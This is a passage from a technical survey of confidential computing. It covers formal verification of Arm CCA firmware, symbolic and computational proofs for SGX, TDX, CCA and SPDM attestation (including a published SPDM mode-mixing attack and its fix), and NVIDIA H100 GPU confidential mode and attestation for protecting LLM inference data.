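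In the prototype, the lower counter could become visible to another core before the cleared entry did. That core could then treat the list as empty and reclaim the list's memory while the list still held a pointer. A barrier instruction fixes this by keeping the two writes in order.

Li and colleagues verified the whole firmware on a simpler machine, where writes happen in program order, rather than on a model of this behaviour. They showed that six conditions make the two machines equivalent for this code. Five came from earlier work on a verified hypervisor. The sixth is that the list is empty whenever the counter is zero.

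#### C and assembly in one proof

Assembly code names the registers it uses, but C code leaves that choice to the compiler. Li and colleagues found an example in the prototype where this difference hides a leak. An assembly routine sets register x5 to zero and calls a C function. The C function happens to leave a secret in x5 and calls a second assembly routine, which writes x5 to memory. Combining separate specifications of the three pieces leads to the conclusion that the program writes zero, when it actually writes the secret.

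Their method marks a register as Unknown after a C call unless Arm's published calling convention fixes its value. Assembly code may overwrite an Unknown register but not use its value, and no register may be Unknown when control returns to untrusted software. The method works with any compiler that follows the convention, but it assumes the compiler translates the C correctly. Ironclad and Serval avoided that assumption by checking machine code.

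### Size, defects and speed

The RMM prototype had about 3,200 lines of C and 300 of assembly, and the parts of the EL3 monitor that matter at run time had 100 lines of C and 700 of assembly. The proof covers all of this code except 600 lines of assembly for initialisation. The Coq development has 20,600 lines in 45 layers, of which nine deal with the page tables and five with running a virtual processor. About 13,300 of the lines are proofs rather than models or specifications, which is 3.6 lines of proof per line of verified code. That is about half of Komodo's ratio, although a line of C usually does more than a line of Komodo's assembly. Li and colleagues do not give the effort in person-years.

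Arm's developers confirmed the defects and used the results to improve the firmware. Besides the missing barrier, they included wrong boundary checks and code that released locks it did not hold. Three others had direct security consequences:

- Neither the RMM nor the EL3 monitor cleared certain registers before returning to the hypervisor, so parts of a realm's processor state could leak.
- The RMM checked a page it shared with the hypervisor before entering a realm, but not again after leaving it. Another core could delegate the page in between, and the RMM's next access would then cause a fault that could stop the RMM.
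- The hypervisor could create two data pages for the same address in a realm and swap one for the other, so the realm would see its data change.

The last defect placed two pages at one address, the reverse of a double mapping, where one page has two addresses. The team found the defect only during the security proof.

The theorem does not cover side channels, deliberately induced hardware faults or attackers with physical access. The proof also left out the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation. *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* covers CCA's attestation protocol separately.

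A software model of the new architecture could run the firmware but gave no realistic timings, so the team measured performance on an existing four-core Arm board. That board had no Realm world or granule protection table, and the team imitated the extra work in software. A round trip from a virtual machine to the hypervisor rose from 362 to 1,865 nanoseconds because each one now passes through the RMM and the EL3 monitor. For most applications, the overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine stayed below 8%. The worst case was 18%, for the database MongoDB.

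The number of round trips explains much of this. The caching program Memcached made about a million exits to the hypervisor in a nine-second run. Each exit took an extra 1.5 microseconds, and the exits were split between two processors, so they added 0.75 seconds, or about 8%, to the run. A program that mostly computes would slow down less, but none of the seven benchmarks ran an AI model.

Outsiders can rerun the proofs in a few hours. The repository, VeriGu's *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, contains syntax trees that a tool generated from the C code. Licence terms kept the firmware's source out of the repository, so readers could check the theorem about the trees but couldn't compare the trees with the C code.

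### Arm's own checks

Arm also needed to keep checking its firmware as it was being developed. *A Verification Methodology for the Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture* (Fox, Stockwell et al., 2023) describes a combination of interactive theorem proving, model checking and concurrency-aware testing that Arm's product teams adopted. Four of the seven authors worked at Amazon Web Services, which later verified a component of its own hypervisor.

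The method starts from the specification of the RMM's commands, which lists when each command must fail, what result it must produce when it succeeds, and which parts of the state it may change. For example, a command to delegate a page must return an error if the address is not on a 4 KB boundary or if the page is already delegated. Much of the specification is machine-readable.

*Verification of the Realm Management Monitor ABI* (Vafeiadi Bila, 2024) describes how Arm's engineers checked the specification itself in HOL4, a proof assistant comparable to Coq, because code that correctly follows a flawed specification would be insecure. The engineers translated each command by hand into a relation between the state before it and the state after it, which exposed ambiguous passages in the specification. They also wrote functions that carry out the commands and proved that the functions for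 22 hypervisor commands satisfy the relation. They can run these functions in HOL4 to take a realm from creation to destruction, and a command with contradictory conditions would show up as a step that cannot happen.

They then proved an ownership invariant over the specification. One of its rules is that a data page appears only once in the protected address space and only its owner can reach it. Li and colleagues needed the same fact about the code. The invariant covers the ownership of pages and virtual processors, but not the contents of registers when a realm stops, where the prototype had leaked information.

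For the C code, Arm generates a test program, called a harness, from each command's conditions. The harness fills the registers and the RMM's records with arbitrary values and checks which failure conditions apply. It then runs the command and asserts that the result matches the specification. CBMC, a model checker for C, then looks for values that make an assertion fail. When the specification changes, Arm can regenerate the harness.

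A harness runs one command by itself, so it cannot reveal a race between two cores. Concurrency-aware testing runs commands together to find such races, but it covers only the orders that were tested.

Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *Verifying components of Arm® Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* that CBMC found several violations in the code, which Arm's engineers confirmed and fixed. Wu and colleagues used ESBMC to see whether a second model checker would find anything that CBMC had missed.

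### A second model checker

Wu and colleagues ran both CBMC and ESBMC on the harnesses for eight commands. ESBMC works on the same principle as CBMC, but it parses C with the front end of Clang, a widely used compiler, and models memory differently.

| Command | Purpose | Violations, CBMC | Violations, ESBMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMI_GRANULE_DELEGATE | Move a page into the Realm world | 0 | 0 |
| RMI_GRANULE_UNDELEGATE | Return a page to the hypervisor | 1 | 1 |
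| RMI_FEATURES | Report supported features | 0 | 0 |
| RMI_REC_AUX_COUNT | Count a virtual processor's extra pages | 1 | 1 |
| RMI_REC_DESTROY | Destroy a virtual processor | 20 | 20 |
| RMI_REALM_ACTIVATE | Make a realm ready to run | 0 | 3 |
| RMI_REALM_DESTROY | Destroy a realm | 1 | 17 |
| RMI_DATA_DESTROY | Remove a data page | 22 | At least 26 |

ESBMC reported 23 violations that CBMC did not, but these are failed assertions, and one mistake can cause many of them. Wu and colleagues confirmed one mistake, in the command that destroys a realm. The code converts a pointer to an integer and treats the highest 4,095 values as error codes. ESBMC checked the case where an ordinary object has such an address, but CBMC did not. An Arm engineer had already written a fix, which was waiting for review. A CBMC developer confirmed that CBMC's memory model was wrong.

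In slides for an October 2024 talk, Wu and colleagues listed the extra violations in the other two commands as unconfirmed, with Arm's engineers still investigating. ESBMC's traces run to hundreds or thousands of program states, so telling a real bug from a false alarm is slow. The study is therefore better evidence that CBMC misses violations than that the RMM has 23 bugs. A clean result from one model checker depends on the tool's memory model as well as the loop bound, and both are assumptions.

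CBMC and ESBMC both finished most commands within seconds when ESBMC stopped at the first violation. When ESBMC had to report every violation, it solved a separate formula for each assertion and took minutes per command, and removing a data page exceeded the 5,000-second limit. CBMC reports all violations by default and stays fast because it reuses work from one formula to the next.

### Depth and upkeep

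Fox and colleagues consider their work the most thorough use of formal techniques on any commercially viable confidential-computing design. It covers more of the development process than Li and colleagues' Coq project but proves less about the code. Li and colleagues proved that the C and assembly code keeps a realm's data secret with any number of cores. A model checker that examines one C function at a time would not have found the missing barrier or the uncleared registers.

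In principle, Arm's CBMC and HOL4 results combine into a similar argument, because CBMC shows that the code meets the specification and HOL4 shows that the specification preserves ownership. But an engineer translated the specification into HOL4 by hand, and no tool checks that the two versions agree. The CBMC work also covered only part of the firmware. For instance, the eight commands in Wu and colleagues' study do not include those that build page tables or enter a realm, which took up 14 layers of the Coq proof.

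Arm's method is much easier to maintain. After a change to the C code, the harness has to be run again, and Arm has been adding these runs to its automatic checks on new code. In the Coq proof, a change to the C code produces a new syntax tree, and someone who understands the proof may have to repair the affected layer and the layers that depend on it. The proof's repository also requires Coq 8.4.6 and a parser generator from November 2015.

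### The firmware of 2026

The RMM that Arm and its partners develop today is TF-RMM, which is open source. In their 2023 follow-up, *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, Li and colleagues wrote that the verified prototype had since become open source and was still changing. It had changed a great deal by version 0.8.0, which Trusted Firmware's *Realm Management Monitor* (2026) documents.

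Even the basic commands differ. The prototype had separate commands to create a data page and to map it in the protected range, while the command list in Vafeiadi Bila's slides no longer has separate commands for mapping and unmapping protected data. Recent versions also add larger features, including Planes, which divides a realm into several isolated parts, and the management of separate memory-encryption contexts. Version 0.7.0 moved attestation and random-number generation out of the RMM's core into less privileged programs, which limits the damage if one of them has a flaw.

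Device assignment is the most important addition for AI services. *RealmEye* (2026), which proposes a way to inspect running realms, notes that AI inference increasingly relies on accelerators that CCA does not natively cover. Device assignment lets a realm check a device's attestation and then grant the device access to the realm's memory. It adds 19 commands, as many as the whole prototype had, and code for encrypted communication with devices. In 2024, Vafeiadi Bila listed device assignment and Planes as current and future work for the HOL4 model.

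The release notes for versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.0 describe the following checks:

- CBMC, with new harness support for the Planes commands. Every one of the three releases lists wider CBMC coverage as future work.
- Static analysers, which look for suspicious patterns without running the program: Coverity, Cppcheck and clang-tidy.
- Unit tests, and a build option that detects undefined behaviour in C while the program runs.

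Fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, was also still planned in all three. The notes mention no Coq proof for these versions. The bugs they list as fixed include a deadlock when creating a virtual processor, an unlock that did not belong in an error path, a missing alignment check, and a wrong value for the memory-encryption policy in the attestation report. The locking errors and missing checks resemble those that Li and colleagues found in the prototype. The code for device assignment also needed many fixes to its locking and state changes.

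Companies are preparing products that can run realms, but these sources don't establish whether customers can buy or rent a server that does. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that no hardware was available and that the necessary extension was optional from version 9.3 of the architecture. A year later, Vafeiadi Bila wrote that many chip makers were aiming for version 1.1 of the RMM specification, then an early draft. One of TF-RMM's six maintainers works at NVIDIA and the others at Arm. The new platforms listed in TF-RMM's release notes are Arm reference designs, including software simulations, and an emulated server board.

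A hospital that receives a realm's attestation report can use the firmware measurement to find the matching release. If that release is 0.8.0, the 2022 theorem does not apply. The hospital would have to rely on partial model checking, ordinary testing and the general design. The code that would connect its realm to an AI accelerator is among the newest.

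## Formal models of attestation protocols, 2020 to 2025

Even a fully proved RMM would not protect the hospital if an operator could get the hospital's Verifier to accept a report from another machine or from last month. Whether an operator can do this depends on the messages between the chip, the TEE and the Verifier. From 2020 on, researchers applied symbolic protocol analysis to Intel's and Arm's attestation schemes, and then to the protocol a processor uses to check an attached device such as a GPU.

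### Building a model

*Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn, 2023) models a simplified version of Intel's data-centre attestation for SGX. The model has four parties: an enclave, the Quoting Enclave on the same machine, Intel's certification service and a relying party. Intel certifies the Quoting Enclave's key and the machine's identifier directly, without the second enclave used in the real scheme. The relying party checks Intel's signature and the Quoting Enclave's, then compares the measurement and data in the quote with the values it expects.

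In Tamarin, each step of a protocol is a rule. Here is a stripped-down rule for signing a quote, in which p is the machine, k its signing key, m the enclave's measurement and n the relying party's nonce:

[ In(n), !Key(p, k), !Enclave(p, m) ] —[ Produced(p, m, n) ]→ [ Out(m, n, sign(⟨m, n⟩, k)) ]

The left side lists what the step needs: a nonce from the network and a machine with a signing key and an enclave. A fact with an exclamation mark remains available after the step. On the right side, the machine sends the quote. The label in the middle marks the event so that a property can refer to it, and has no effect on the protocol.

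The attacker controls the network, but no rule lets them make a signature without the key. Any further powers need rules of their own. Antonino and colleagues let the attacker run enclaves and take over other SGX machines, including their signing keys, which in the same notation is

[ !Key(p, k) ] —[ Leaked(p) ]→ [ Out(k) ]

The property a relying party wants is that an accepted report came from a genuine TEE in answer to this nonce:

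for all p, m, n, t: Accepted(p, m, n) @ t ⇒ (∃ u < t: Produced(p, m, n) @ u) or (∃ v < t: Leaked(p) @ v)

- **For all p, m, n, t.** The claim covers every machine, measurement, nonce and moment, in runs with any number of machines and simultaneous exchanges.
- **Accepted(p, m, n) @ t.** At time t, the relying party finished all its checks on a report from machine p with measurement m and the nonce n that it had sent.
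- **∃ u < t: Produced(p, m, n) @ u.** Machine p signed the same measurement and nonce at some earlier time u. The relying party had just chosen n at random, so p must have signed after the request.
- **∃ v < t: Leaked(p) @ v.** Otherwise, the attacker already had p's key. Someone with that key can sign anything, so the property promises nothing about p from then on. It still rules out using p's key to forge a report from another machine.

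Tamarin looks for a run that violates the formula. It may find one, prove that none exists, or never finish, since no method can decide all such questions. A user can help by stating intermediate facts for it to prove first. ProVerif checks similar properties, but its models usually describe each party as a process with steps in a fixed order, a difference that mattered for the GPU protocol.

Antonino and colleagues proved that quotes are authentic in their simplified SGX protocol. They needed this result for a larger design in which an SGX enclave attests on behalf of AMD confidential VMs that predate SEV-SNP. The attestation built into those VMs could convince only one designated party.

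### Intel's and Arm's protocols

Muhammad Usama Sardar and colleagues at TU Dresden used ProVerif to model the manufacturers' protocols in more detail. They began in 2020 with SGX's older attestation scheme and its data-centre scheme, then moved to TDX, whose attestation is largely based on SGX's.

Intel's documents made TDX attestation difficult to model formally. Intel had asked researchers for feedback on the new design, and Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer responded in 2021 with *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification*. Writing the protocol in a formal language exposed several subtle discrepancies in Intel's specifications that could lead to flawed designs or code. *Understanding Trust Assumptions for Attestation in Confidential Computing* (2022) called the SGX and TDX protocols "poorly specified by Intel" and suggested that Intel was deliberately obscuring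 what customers have to trust. The discrepancies show that the documents were poor, but they are not evidence that Intel obscured anything deliberately.

Sardar also asked on Intel's public forum about missing TDX documents and an unclear field. According to the models' documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the group drew on the specifications, its experience with SGX, and long discussions with Intel and Arm. The models are therefore partly reconstructions, and their proofs apply to the products only if the reconstructions are correct.

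*Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, by Sardar, Fossati, Frost and Xiong, gives the most detailed model. For TDX, it models the processor, the TDX Module, the confidential VM, the host, the Quoting Enclave and the Verifier separately. The confidential VM hashes the Verifier's nonce and its own public key, and puts the result in the report. The processor and the TDX Module each log an event with the claims they contribute, and the Verifier logs an event when it accepts the quote. Integrity means that the claims the Verifier accepts match those the processor and the TDX Module logged.

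The model also includes the initialisation phase, in which the second Intel enclave certifies the Quoting Enclave's signing key. Anyone who controlled the second enclave could certify their own key and use it to sign any quote. A model that starts with the key already certified does not capture this dependence.

Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Formal Verification of Attested TLS*, summarise the results:

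| Evidence | Integrity | Freshness | Secrecy of keys | Authentication of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDX, with the TCB Intel claimed | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| TDX, with the TCB the researchers proposed | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Arm CCA, platform statement | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Arm CCA, realm statement | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The top row concerns the list of components that Intel's 2021 white paper told customers they had to trust. If an attacker controls everything outside that list, none of the four properties holds. With a corrected list, the first three hold, so the error was in the list. Sardar reported the error, and by 2023 Intel had put a corrected white paper at the same web address.

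Arm's freshness failure arises because CCA splits its evidence into two statements. The RMM signs the realm statement, which contains the Verifier's nonce. A separate security subsystem signs the platform statement, which authenticates the RMM's public key but does not contain the nonce. That key links the two statements, but the Verifier cannot tell from the nonce when the hardware signed the platform statement.

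Authentication fails in every row because the evidence does not identify whose machine produced it. An attacker can run the same public software on their own genuine machine and return equally valid evidence. Attested TLS, which combines the attestation report with an encrypted connection, is meant to fix this.

### Proving that forgery is hard

Symbolic models assume that signatures cannot be forged. In a computational model, messages are bit strings, the attacker is any efficient randomized program, and a scheme is secure if every such program has only a negligible chance of success. In *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025) gave what they believe is the first machine-checked proof in the computational model that remote attestation resists forgery. They wrote the proof in SSProve, a library for cryptographic proofs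 in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq).

The proof builds on a standard game in which the attacker gets a public key and can request signatures on any messages. The attacker wins by producing a valid message-signature pair that the signer never issued, even if the signer had already signed that message.

Zain and colleagues turn the game into a comparison of two systems. The real one checks a signature with the ordinary verification algorithm. The ideal one keeps a list of every pair it has signed and accepts only pairs on the list, so forgery is impossible by construction. An attacker A interacts with one of them and outputs 0 or 1 as a guess about which it is. The attacker's advantage is

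Adv(A) = | Pr[A outputs 1 with the real system] − Pr[A outputs 1 with the ideal system] |

The real system would accept a forgery and the ideal one would reject it, so anyone who can forge can tell the two apart.

The proof defines real and ideal attestation in the same way and reduces the security of attestation to that of signatures. Any attack that distinguished real from ideal attestation would also distinguish real from ideal signatures, so attestation creates no new way to forge. A symbolic proof assumes that signatures are unforgeable, whereas this one states which property the signature scheme must have and shows that attestation needs no more.

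Zain and colleagues could not prove that the individual signature operations are secure, although textbook treatments had led them to expect they could, and this leaves a significant gap in the result. One obstacle is that their definition requires the attacker's advantage to be exactly zero, which no practical signature scheme can achieve because an attacker's random guess is occasionally right. They did prove security for the signature protocol as a whole, but they argue only informally that this amounts to the same kind of security.

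The proof also covers a generic exchange between one machine and one Verifier. It does not include Intel's certificate chain or a protocol with several modes, where an attacker may be able to combine messages from different modes. Symbolic tools are better at finding such attacks.

### SPDM

AI services usually run their models on GPUs, which the CPU's attestation report does not cover, so the CPU side has to check the GPU separately. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is an industry standard for this check from the Distributed Management Task Force (DMTF), whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA. AdaCore's *NVIDIA* (2023) describes a joint project to implement part of SPDM 1.1 for NVIDIA's firmware.

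The side that asks is called the Requester and the device that answers is the Responder. Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023), in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, describe the usual order of messages:

1. The two sides agree on a protocol version, optional features and cryptographic algorithms.
2. The Requester fetches the device's certificates and sends a random challenge, which the device signs to show that it holds the matching private key.
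3. The Requester asks for measurements of the device's firmware or configuration. The device usually signs them.
4. The two sides agree on session keys and use them to encrypt their traffic.

On an emulated device, start-up with certificates took about 66 milliseconds.

Step 4 has three modes. In two of them, the sides use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute, and the device signs a record of the conversation. These two modes differ in whether the public keys come from certificates or were installed in advance. By default, only the device proves its identity. The third mode derives the session keys from a secret key that both sides received during manufacturing. Using the right session key proves knowledge of this pre-shared key, so the third mode authenticates both sides.

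*Formal Analysis of SPDM* (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023) was the first substantial security analysis of the protocol. DMTF's own public analysis was three pages long. The researchers spent six to seven person-months extracting the protocol's possible sequences of steps from almost 200 pages of prose specification and modelling them in Tamarin. The whole protocol was too large for the tool, so they made four models, one for device attestation and one for each of the three ways of agreeing on keys.

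All the main properties held. Signed measurements came from the device the Requester intended to query, provided that the device's key was genuine. Each mode could authenticate both sides, and the attacker could not learn the session secret of two authenticated parties. The proof that a stolen session key does not expose earlier traffic required limiting each step to one use per session.

They also listed weaknesses in the design:

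- In the pre-shared key mode, the device may omit its nonce. Protection against replay then depends on a session number to which each side contributes only two bytes, or 65,536 possible values.
- Manufacturers may add commands of their own, and a careless command that reuses the protocol's secrets could undo its guarantees.
- SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices. The specification suggests putting a hardware identifier in the certificate, but nothing in the protocol checks that the key belongs to that hardware.

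### An attack that combined two modes

Most of these proofs considered one mode at a time, although a real device may support all three. Cremers, Dax and Naska (2024), in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication*, put them all into a single Tamarin model with 71 rules. They expected it to be secure, but Tamarin found an attack on the pre-shared key mode that requires no secret key:

1. The attacker starts a session in certificate mode and sends a random value, as any Requester may.
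2. The device replies with its own random value. Both sides compute the same secret and derive session keys from it.
3. Instead of the certificate mode's final message, the attacker sends the final message of the pre-shared key mode, protected with the session keys.
4. The device decrypts the message, checks it with the keys it has stored and finds it valid. It then treats the attacker as a partner who knows the pre-shared key.

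In pre-shared key mode, the session keys prove identity because they come from the shared secret, but in certificate mode they prove only that the sender took part in the earlier exchange. The device stored both kinds of key in the same place and did not check which mode it was in.

The researchers carried out the attack on DMTF's reference implementation, which had been vulnerable since its first release in December 2021. DMTF registered the flaw with a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. Of the other implementations the researchers could examine, only one, written in Rust, supported pre-shared keys, and it was vulnerable too. The attack lets an impostor pose as the device's controller, but it does not make a counterfeit GPU look genuine to the processor, which would be the greater danger for the hospital's data.

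A small repair makes the device record whether a session began with a pre-shared key and reject a final message from the wrong mode. With this check in the model, Tamarin proved authentication in all three modes, measurement integrity and the secrecy of the session secret. The proofs ran in under three hours, but the project took three to four person-months on top of the earlier work. DMTF changed the standard and the reference code.

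The 2023 proofs were valid but did not cover combinations of modes. Cremers and colleagues add that a model built from processes would probably have missed the attack even if it had included all the modes. A modeler would naturally write the pre-shared key mode as one process, in which the final message can only follow that mode's own opening message, a restriction the standard did not have. Cremers and colleagues recommend rechecking older models of large protocols for similar hidden assumptions. The TDX and CCA models were also built from processes, in ProVerif, but a single request and reply leaves less room for such a mistake than SPDM does.

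The repaired model covers SPDM 1.2. Version 1.3 let a Requester install any number of new public keys during a protocol run, which the researchers criticised as another poorly controlled way to change a device's secrets. The standard has since reached version 1.4 (PQShield, *Post-quantum security in platform management*).

### Secret keys, correct firmware and a careful verifier

All these models assume that the hardware keeps its signing key secret. Antonino and colleagues let the attacker steal keys from other machines, but not from the one being attested. The SPDM models likewise assume that keys installed during manufacturing remain secret. Researchers have since extracted attestation keys from real machines with physical attacks.

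The models also assume that trusted firmware follows the protocol and reports its measurements correctly. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) points out that the ProVerif work on TDX covers only attestation, not the confidentiality and integrity of memory. Newer protocols make the same assumption. In *PRA-TLS*, Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) used Tamarin to check a protocol that attests both an enclave and the application that calls it. Their trusted components include the firmware, the bootloader, the whole Linux kernel and the program that collects the evidence, and they exclude attacks that exploit a flaw in any of these.

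The third assumption is that the Verifier makes every check, with the correct root key and the right reference values, before the "Accepted" event in the example property occurs. According to *SoK Attestation in Confidential Computing*, the analysis of Arm CCA assumes that the Verifier already has the platform's genuine public key. *Formal Foundations for SCONE attestation and Intel SGX Data Center Attestation Primitives* treats the policy, which lists the components a Verifier must check, as something to verify separately, because a mistake in it can expose data even when the protocol is sound. With SPDM, a Requester can ask for unsigned measurements, which Cremers and colleagues left out of their models because such measurements provide no authentication.

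## GPUs with confidential computing, 2023 to 2026

The hospital's confidential VM protects patient notes in the CPU and its memory, but most of a large language model's arithmetic runs on a GPU. Until 2023, no commercial GPU could keep those notes from the company operating the server.

A small model can run without a GPU. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters inside TDX and SGX, on Intel processors with built-in circuits for matrix arithmetic. The protection reduced throughput by less than 10% in their main tests, and on one processor each new token arrived in well under 200 milliseconds, about the time a person takes to read a word. They found that this set-up can be cheaper than a confidential GPU. But the 70-billion-parameter model was too large for the memory attached to one processor, and the models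 in 2026 benchmarks have up to 397 billion parameters. When the 70-billion-parameter model was spread over two processors, each token took more than 200 milliseconds, partly because the processors have to encrypt everything they exchange.

Attaching an ordinary GPU to a confidential VM would undo the protection. The CPU treats every device as untrusted, so the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, and the VM would have to send it the patient notes unencrypted. An administrator of the host could then read the notes on the GPU through the address ranges it exposes over PCIe, the connection between a processor and its devices. Academic designs for confidential GPUs date from 2018, but only a manufacturer could change the chips.

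### CC mode on the H100

NVIDIA introduced its confidential-computing mode (CC mode) with the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) dates early access to July 2023 and general release to February 2024. CC mode works only with a confidential VM on an AMD or Intel processor. Existing AI programs need few or no changes to run in it.

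The fullest outside account comes from a team at IBM Research and Ohio State University. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, modified NVIDIA's open-source driver to log its traffic with the GPU, intercepted calls from the closed-source parts, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They identified four kinds of engine that enforce CC mode:

- The Foundation Security Processor checks the signatures on other firmware when the GPU starts.
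- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU's resources and agrees on encryption keys with the driver in the VM.
- SEC2, a security processor, checks signed commands and wipes memory that a program has finished with.
- Copy engines move data between the GPU and the computer's main memory, and encrypt or decrypt it on the way.

CC mode sets aside most of the GPU's memory as a protected region that the host cannot read. Once a computing core has accessed this region, it cannot access anything outside it. Copy engines and the GSP can move data from the protected region to ordinary memory, but they encrypt it first.

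A firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all 4.2 million four-byte fields in the H100's main register range. About 333,000 fields (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error code with CC mode off, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA has not published what each of these remaining registers does, so outsiders cannot tell whether all of them are harmless. CC mode also disables the GPU's performance counters and debugging port, which could otherwise reveal what a program is doing.

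### One request, from the VM to the GPU and back

When the driver starts, it opens an SPDM session with the GSP. The two sides derive 44 keys from the session's shared secret: six for traffic with the GSP, six for SEC2, and 32 for the H100's eight copy engines. Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction of application traffic and one for each direction of driver traffic. The security company CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use when it tested H100s on Google Cloud (*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*, 2025).

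The GPU still cannot read the VM's private memory. Data therefore passes through a staging buffer, also called a bounce buffer, in ordinary memory that the GPU, the VM and the hypervisor can all access. A patient note takes this route:

| Place | What happens there | Who could read the note |
|---|---|---|
| VM's private memory | The server decrypts the hospital's request and splits it into tokens | Software inside the VM; the CPU encrypts the memory against everyone else |
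| Staging buffer | The driver encrypts the tokens and places them here | Nobody without the session key |
| PCIe connection | A copy engine fetches the encrypted tokens | Nobody without the session key |
| GPU's protected memory | The copy engine checks and decrypts the tokens, and the model processes them | The GPU's cores and firmware; the data is in plaintext |
| PCIe connection and staging buffer | A copy engine encrypts the reply with a different key and sends it back | Nobody without the session key |
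| VM's private memory | The driver checks and decrypts the reply, and the server encrypts it for the hospital | Software inside the VM |

The model's weights travel to the GPU in the same way, but only once, when the server loads the model.

The encryption method is AES-GCM, which produces a ciphertext c and an authentication tag t from a key k, a counter value i and a message m:

(c, t) = Encrypt(k, i, m)

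The sender and receiver each keep a copy of the counter and increment it after every message. The tag check fails if the hypervisor alters the ciphertext. It also fails if the hypervisor replays an old message, because the receiver checks the tag with a newer counter value. A counter value must never repeat under the same key, so a long-running service has to replace its keys. According to NVIDIA's release notes (2025), neither the newer Blackwell GPUs nor Hopper's multi-GPU mode could do this yet in August 2025. Users of the Hopper mode had to restart the VM to get new keys.

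Nertney and Mandakolathur describe this route for all data. Gu and colleagues could only infer it for prompts and weights, because the part of NVIDIA's software that encrypts them is closed-source. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) provides some direct evidence from a newer GPU, the B200. Asad and Grunseid moved 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the VM and counted the VM's calls to its decryption library. The calls processed 8.44 GiB, enough to account for the whole transfer.

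### How a GPU proves its identity

NVIDIA burns a unique secret, the device identity key, into every GPU at the factory. Gu and colleagues traced how a Verifier inside the VM gets from that key to a decision:

1. The Verifier collects five certificates. The attestation certificate and the device identity certificate come from the GPU. The driver supplies the other three, which belong to NVIDIA's provisioning authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority.
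2. The Verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It then checks the signatures along the chain.
3. It asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It requests the attestation report. The GPU signs this with an attestation key, which it derives by mixing its factory secret with measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key.
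5. The Verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for them. These come in two signed files, called reference integrity manifests. One covers the driver release and the other the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.
6. It compares the measurements in the report with the reference values.
7. If everything matches, the user or NVIDIA's software switches the GPU to the ready state. Until then, the driver refuses to run any work.

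Revocation matters more for GPU certificates than for most website certificates, which expire within months. Intel (2026) published a sample result in which the GPU's certificate chain is valid until 31 December 9999. To withdraw trust from a chip with a stolen key, NVIDIA has to revoke the chip's certificate, and the Verifier has to check whether it has been revoked.

The ready state guards against careless use, but it does not prove attestation, because anyone with sufficient rights inside the VM can set it manually. CENSUS found that the report does not include the ready state. In development mode, which lets programmers use the performance counters, the GPU is ready from the start, although NVIDIA says that attestation will fail in this mode.

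### What the GPU report covers

The report has room for 64 measurements. Gu and colleagues describe them as hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, and CENSUS gives more detail. Together with a separate block that identifies the versions, the report covers:

- the VBIOS,
- the fuses, which hold settings that NVIDIA fixed permanently at the factory,
- the firmware that the driver loads into the GPU at start-up, including the GSP's,
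- selected hardware settings, from which a Verifier can tell whether the GPU is in CC mode or development mode,
- the version numbers of the driver and the VBIOS.

None of these items identifies the model. The report also omits the weights, the prompt, the reply and the CUDA kernels, which are the programs that run on the GPU's cores. Intel's sample result lists every claim about each GPU: its hardware model and unique identifier, its debugging status, the versions, and the outcome of the checks on the nonce, signatures, certificates and reference values. It has no field for a user's program or data. NVIDIA likewise claims only that attestation shows the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware.

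A GPU must pass attestation before it can run a CUDA program, so the initial attestation report describes a GPU with no model loaded. NVIDIA recommends repeating attestation regularly, but later reports contain the same fields, so they don't describe the model either.

A provider could therefore load a cheaper model onto a genuine H100, and the GPU's report would still pass. The hospital has to rely on the confidential VM to find out which model ran. The VM's measured software must hash the weights before copying them to the GPU, then send back the reply that the GPU produced.

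The driver is a less obvious gap because it runs inside the VM and sets up the encrypted session, so a malicious driver could leak the session keys. CENSUS points out that the GPU measures the firmware the driver loads but cannot verify the driver itself. A matching version number in the report does not show that the driver is unaltered, because an altered driver can load the original firmware. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU side, for example from a measured boot that also covers the disk the driver is stored on. Many launch measurements leave that disk out, as the SEV-SNP examples showed.

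### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

Composite attestation checks CPU and GPU reports together as evidence about one workload. In Intel's Trust Authority service, a program in the VM collects a TDX quote and a report from each GPU, for up to eight GPUs. Intel checks the quote itself and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. It puts both results into a single signed token, with one overall verdict on the GPUs and separate details for each.

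This means the hospital also has to trust both companies' services. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU reports, but it still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status.

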